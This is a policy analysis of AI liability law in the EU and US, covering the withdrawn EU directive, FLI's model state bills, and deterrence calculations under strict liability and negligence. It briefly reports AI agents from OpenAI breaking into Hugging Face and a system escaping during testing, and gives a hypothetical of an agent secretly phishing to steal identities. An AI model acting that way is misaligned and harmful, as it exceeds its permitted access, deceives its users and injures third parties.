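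Not every country will be ready in time. Austria's consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November 2026, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive generally cannot create duties between private parties until a country has written it into national law. An Austrian victim might therefore have to rely on the old law for a while, although courts must interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as they can.

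### New calls for a liability law in 2026

The debate revived after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. Even if the revised directive had already applied, Hugging Face would probably have had no claim under it, because a business cannot use it to recover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. The directive also may not cover a system that escapes during testing, since that system may not be on the market yet.

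FLI seems to have said little in public about the withdrawal, and BEUC's list of signatories to the April 2025 letter does not include it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk, FLI's head of European policy and research, in October 2026 for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Uuk said that several MEPs thought the recent incidents pointed to gaps in the law, and that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large AI companies ran experiments that could cause harm. He was mostly reporting the MEPs' views, so his remarks are weak evidence of what FLI now wants from the EU.

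When the Parliament debated AI on 22 October, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, called for a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that Europe needed less regulation. Stanciuc adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested something similar to van Sparrentak's proposal for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

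The Commission did not reverse the withdrawal. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for blocking the directive and said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Twenty months after promising to consider another proposal, the Commission had not put one forward.

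## FLI's model bills for US states and the dispute over deterrence, 2023 to 2026

FLI was already arguing for strict liability outside Europe in April 2023, three weeks after its open letter calling for a six-month pause in the largest AI experiments. In *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), FLI asked governments to make developers strictly liable for harm from general-purpose systems and from systems likely to perform critical functions. Deployers would share the liability if the developer had authorised the deployment, even implicitly. FLI's reasoning didn't quite fit its request, because it wanted companies to pay for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence.

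Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, developed the idea further in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. In the section *How to not build AGI*, he proposed strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. A developer could return to fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. In the appendices, he also proposed making executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Aguirre, who was writing in a personal capacity, saw liability mainly as a measure governments could introduce quickly while they prepared regulation. Ultimately, he wrote, "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public".

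### Two model bills

In July 2026 FLI published two model bills by Alex Tsalidis, which any state legislator can introduce with or without changes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026) presented the more ambitious bill on 24 July. That bill deals with the large-scale harm for which Aguirre thought liability was the wrong tool.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable if a model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The totals for deaths and injuries can come from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a general-purpose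 model capable of such a catastrophe. FLI put the 10²⁶ threshold in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. That threshold is a thousand times the one Fernandez proposed for Europe.

The bill declares the development, training and release of these models an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to decide whether it is. Without a statute, they might well rule against the victims. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they saw AI as socially useful. Like Weil, Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the existing doctrine already fits advanced AI.

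Only frontier developers would owe damages under this bill. Deployers, distributors, cloud providers, end users, suppliers of data and tools, and universities would be exempt, though they would remain liable under other laws. The bill would also void indemnity clauses, in which a customer promises to reimburse the developer for damages. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, and a developer could not use its terms of service to force them into arbitration.

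For open-weight models, developers would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by altered copies. The rule applies to any "high-capability AI model", a term the bill does not define. It is also unclear whether the general rule, which has no five-year limit, would still apply after the five years.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms too, so the kidney patient could use it. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Courts have started to move in this direction on their own. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

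Victims would still have to show a defect. Besides applying the state's existing tests, a court would consider whether people could really control the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security measures, and whether it had tested the model properly before release. These factors come close to a test of whether the developer was careful, but the developer could not win merely by showing it had followed the state of the art. It would also have to keep records of its tests and incidents for at least six years, and if it failed to produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable.

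FLI's summary of this bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), wrongly says that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on start-ups. Under the bill, distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable if their own conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm, so a victim could collect the whole sum from a start-up that deployed a defective model. FLI also describes the bill as limited to models trained with 10²⁶ operations, but it covers anyone who controls a sufficiently dangerous general-purpose model, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

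### A blackout under both bills

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its parameters. Two years later, criminals fine-tune a copy to remove its safeguards and use it to break into a power company's control system. A million people lose electricity for three days, and one man dies when his ventilator stops.

His family could sue under the catastrophic-harm bill even though only one person died, because the blackout significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. They would have to prove that the model caused the blackout, that the blackout caused his death, and that such a catastrophe was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability should not be difficult to show, since people often strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The developer could not use its test results as a defense. The bill would not hold the criminals liable, because they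 are not frontier developers. It would not hold the power company liable either, even if its security was poor. The family would have to sue both under other laws.

Under the product liability bill, the developer could argue that the criminals had altered the model so substantially that they had become its manufacturer. This defence would probably fail, because the developer would have to prove that the alteration was unforeseeable, and the bill excludes any modification that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable.

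The family would still have to prove a defect. They could argue that the safeguards were not reasonably robust against fine-tuning, a factor in the bill. The developer could answer that nobody knows how to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The court might then say that a company with no way to protect a model this dangerous should not have published it, but American courts seldom rule that way. Under the catastrophic-harm bill, the family would not have to make this argument. But if the criminals had shut down one bakery instead of the power grid, the bakery's owner could rely only on the product liability bill and existing law.

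### Developers that cannot pay

FLI says in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The earlier numerical example supports this, but it assumed that the developer could pay for a $1 billion accident. Now suppose the developer has only $100 million. As before, it earns $10 million from a release, and a $2 million test cuts the chance of the accident from 3% to 1.5%.

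Under strict liability, the developer expects 10 − 3% × 100 = 7 if it skips the test and 10 − 2 − 1.5% × 100 = 6.5 if it tests, so it skips the test. Under negligence, a developer that has tested owes nothing, so it expects 8 with the test and 7 without it, and it tests. The choices differ because the test costs 2 under both rules but saves the developer 3 in expected damages under negligence and only 1.5 under strict liability. As a result, society's expected loss is 20 under strict liability and 7 under negligence.

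| What the developer can pay | Strict liability: skip test / test | What it does | Negligence: skip test / test | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 / 6.5 | Releases untested | 7 / 8 | Tests and releases |
| 200 | 4 / 5 | Tests and releases | 4 / 8 | Tests and releases |
| 600 | −8 / −1 | Does not release | −8 / 8 | Tests and releases |
| 1,000 | −20 / −7 | Does not release | −20 / 8 | Tests and releases |

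A strictly liable developer starts testing when it has more than about 133 to lose, and cancels the release when it has about 533 to lose. Between those figures it tests and releases, as it would under negligence. Strict liability therefore has its full effect on activity only for companies that can pay for a large part of the harm.

Negligence does better than strict liability in the first row only if victims can prove that the developer skipped the test. If they succeed less than two-thirds of the time, skipping it costs the developer less than 2 in expected damages, which is less than the test costs. FLI calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden", and if victims fail to prove it even half the time, the poor developer skips the test under both rules.

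The catastrophic-harm bill preserves negligence claims, but they would do little for deterrence here. Strict liability would already take all of the developer's assets, so the developer would lose nothing more if a court also found it negligent.

FLI's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, which the biggest AI companies could pay, but a pandemic could do thousands of times more damage. If every sum in the example were a thousand times larger, a company with $100 billion would skip a $2 billion test that was well worth its cost. FLI writes that a single failure could do more harm than any insurer can absorb, yet its bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

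### Insurance and punitive damages

Weil has proposed two remedies for this problem: compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

If the developer had to insure itself for the full 1,000, a fair premium would be 30 without the test and 15 with it. It would then keep the model off the market, as would a company that could pay the full amount itself. Even 200 of cover would make the developer test. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the developer has tested, because testing would save a developer nothing if every developer paid the same premium.

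Full insurance cover may also be impossible to buy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in American nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry could get. Victims can collect quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident might do. A state could instead make AI developers buy as much insurance as the market offers and leave their liability uncapped. That would improve on FLI's bill, though victims of the worst catastrophes would still go mostly uncompensated.

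Punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's loss, could make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would also allow them when a smaller accident shows that a company risked causing harm too large for it to pay for.

Suppose the developer with 100 also has a 30% chance of causing a small accident that does 5 in harm, that testing halves this chance too, and that the two accidents never happen together. Without the test, the expected harm from the catastrophe beyond what the developer could pay is 3% × 900 = 27. If courts added 90 in punitive damages to every small accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra 30% × 90, which is also 27. With the test, both figures fall to 13.5. The developer would now expect to lose 21.5 by releasing the model untested and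 7.75 by releasing it tested, so it would not release the model either way.

The calculation works because the same test prevents both the small accident and the catastrophe. If the small accidents came from rude answers and the catastrophe from help with bioweapons, the developer would spend its money on preventing rude answers. The court would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is what experts disagree about most. An award of 90 for a loss of 5 might be overturned on appeal, since the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional.

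FLI's bills fit badly with this remedy. They impose strict liability only when harm reaches the catastrophic threshold, where a developer is least likely to be able to pay. The smaller accidents that could serve as warnings remain under rules that require a defect or fault. Neither bill provides for punitive damages.

### Weil and Frazier

In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which the Senate removed from the budget bill the next month. Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, supported the moratorium, and Weil (2025) replied to him in *The case for AI liability*. According to Weil, Frazier feared that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. In Weil's account, Frazier also thought that norms around AI were too new for tort law and that judges and state governments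 lacked the expertise to apply it consistently.

Weil argued that the point about expertise favors liability. A regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous AI is and which precautions are worth their cost, whereas liability leaves those decisions to companies, which know more, and makes them pay for the harm that follows. He thinks this matters most for people outside the market, such as victims of a cyberattack, who can't take their business to a competitor as an injured customer can.

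This is a good answer for moderate harms that happen often enough for companies to learn from them. It is weaker for catastrophes. A company that believes the chance of one is one in a million will take few precautions under any liability rule, and if it is wrong, the damages will come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Weil also claimed that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because it sets no safety procedures that could differ between states. That is mostly true of procedures, although the product liability bill includes an ordinary compliance rule requiring six years of record-keeping. But states could choose different thresholds, exemptions and time limits. Because FLI's bills would apply to any model accessible within the state, a national company might have to plan for the harshest version.

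Frazier had criticised Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. The bill would make a developer liable when its AI does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails. The bill is narrower than FLI's catastrophic-harm bill in one way, since the AI must do something wrongful, but it has no minimum of 100 deaths. It would therefore give developers a reason to prevent small accidents that FLI's strict liability doesn't cover.

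### Causation, open models and customers

By October 2026 strict liability had gained support, but Kahn (2026) warned in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Strict liability might fail to deter developers partly because causation can be hard to prove. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to reporting that Porcaro cites. Tracing harm to an open-weight model could be harder, because its developer has no logs from a criminal's computer. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can often draw conclusions without looking inside a model, for instance when a self-driving car runs a red light. But this helps mainly when the court already knows whose system was involved.

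Deaths that accumulate over twelve months may not attract the large investigations that will follow a large catastrophe. A family who lost one person to a chatbot's bad advice would apparently have to prove that the same developer's models had caused 99 other deaths that year. The catastrophic-harm bill contains no duty to keep records and no presumption of causation, although the European Commission had proposed a version of such a presumption in 2022. Adding both would help victims of models that run on a company's own servers.

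The objection about open models is stronger. Developers that earn little from a release would still face uncapped liability for five years. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* calls for rules that separate the liability of users from that of researchers, with legal protection for developers of language models. But criminals who use a model to cause a blackout can seldom pay for the damage, and they had no part in the decision to publish the model. FLI's limits also exempt most open-source projects, because few of them will ever use 10²⁶ operations. Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because a state court's judgment has little effect on a company with no assets in the United States. The bill could therefore discourage American releases while equally dangerous foreign models stayed available.

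Kahn's third worry is that a developer liable for what its customers do with a model may prefer to run the medical chatbot or the trading system itself, where it can supervise the model and keep all the revenue. FLI's ban on indemnity clauses adds to this incentive. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI favours giving companies wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate.

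FLI answers that small customers can neither test nor repair the underlying model. This is persuasive for a start-up, but less so for a large power company that connects a model to its control system against the developer's advice. An indemnity from that company would give it a reason to be careful without reducing what victims could collect from the developer. FLI could allow indemnities from large customers and keep the ban for small ones. Even as drafted, the catastrophic-harm bill gives developers little reason to take over ordinary businesses such as recruitment, where a mistake will hardly ever kill 100 people. The bill also does not prohibit developers from charging more for risky uses.

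### Other American proposals

No state legislature appears to have taken up either of FLI's bills by early December 2026, and most competing proposals are weaker. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims under federal law. Deployers could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent; otherwise, victims could still sue the deployer (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). After the hacking incidents of 2026, Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced another bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley had described its standard as reckless design and reckless deployment,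 which is harder to prove than negligence. At his hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill that would limit developers' liability, according to a critical report in The New American, a conservative magazine. Illinois has since joined California and New York in passing a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

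Congress could also preempt FLI's state bills. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published a text. A House draft from June would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A bill that declares AI development abnormally dangerous would be an obvious target. FLI opposes such preemption but has also proposed federal legislation. On 4 December 2026 it published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing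 before companies use or deploy advanced systems and ban the most dangerous ones.
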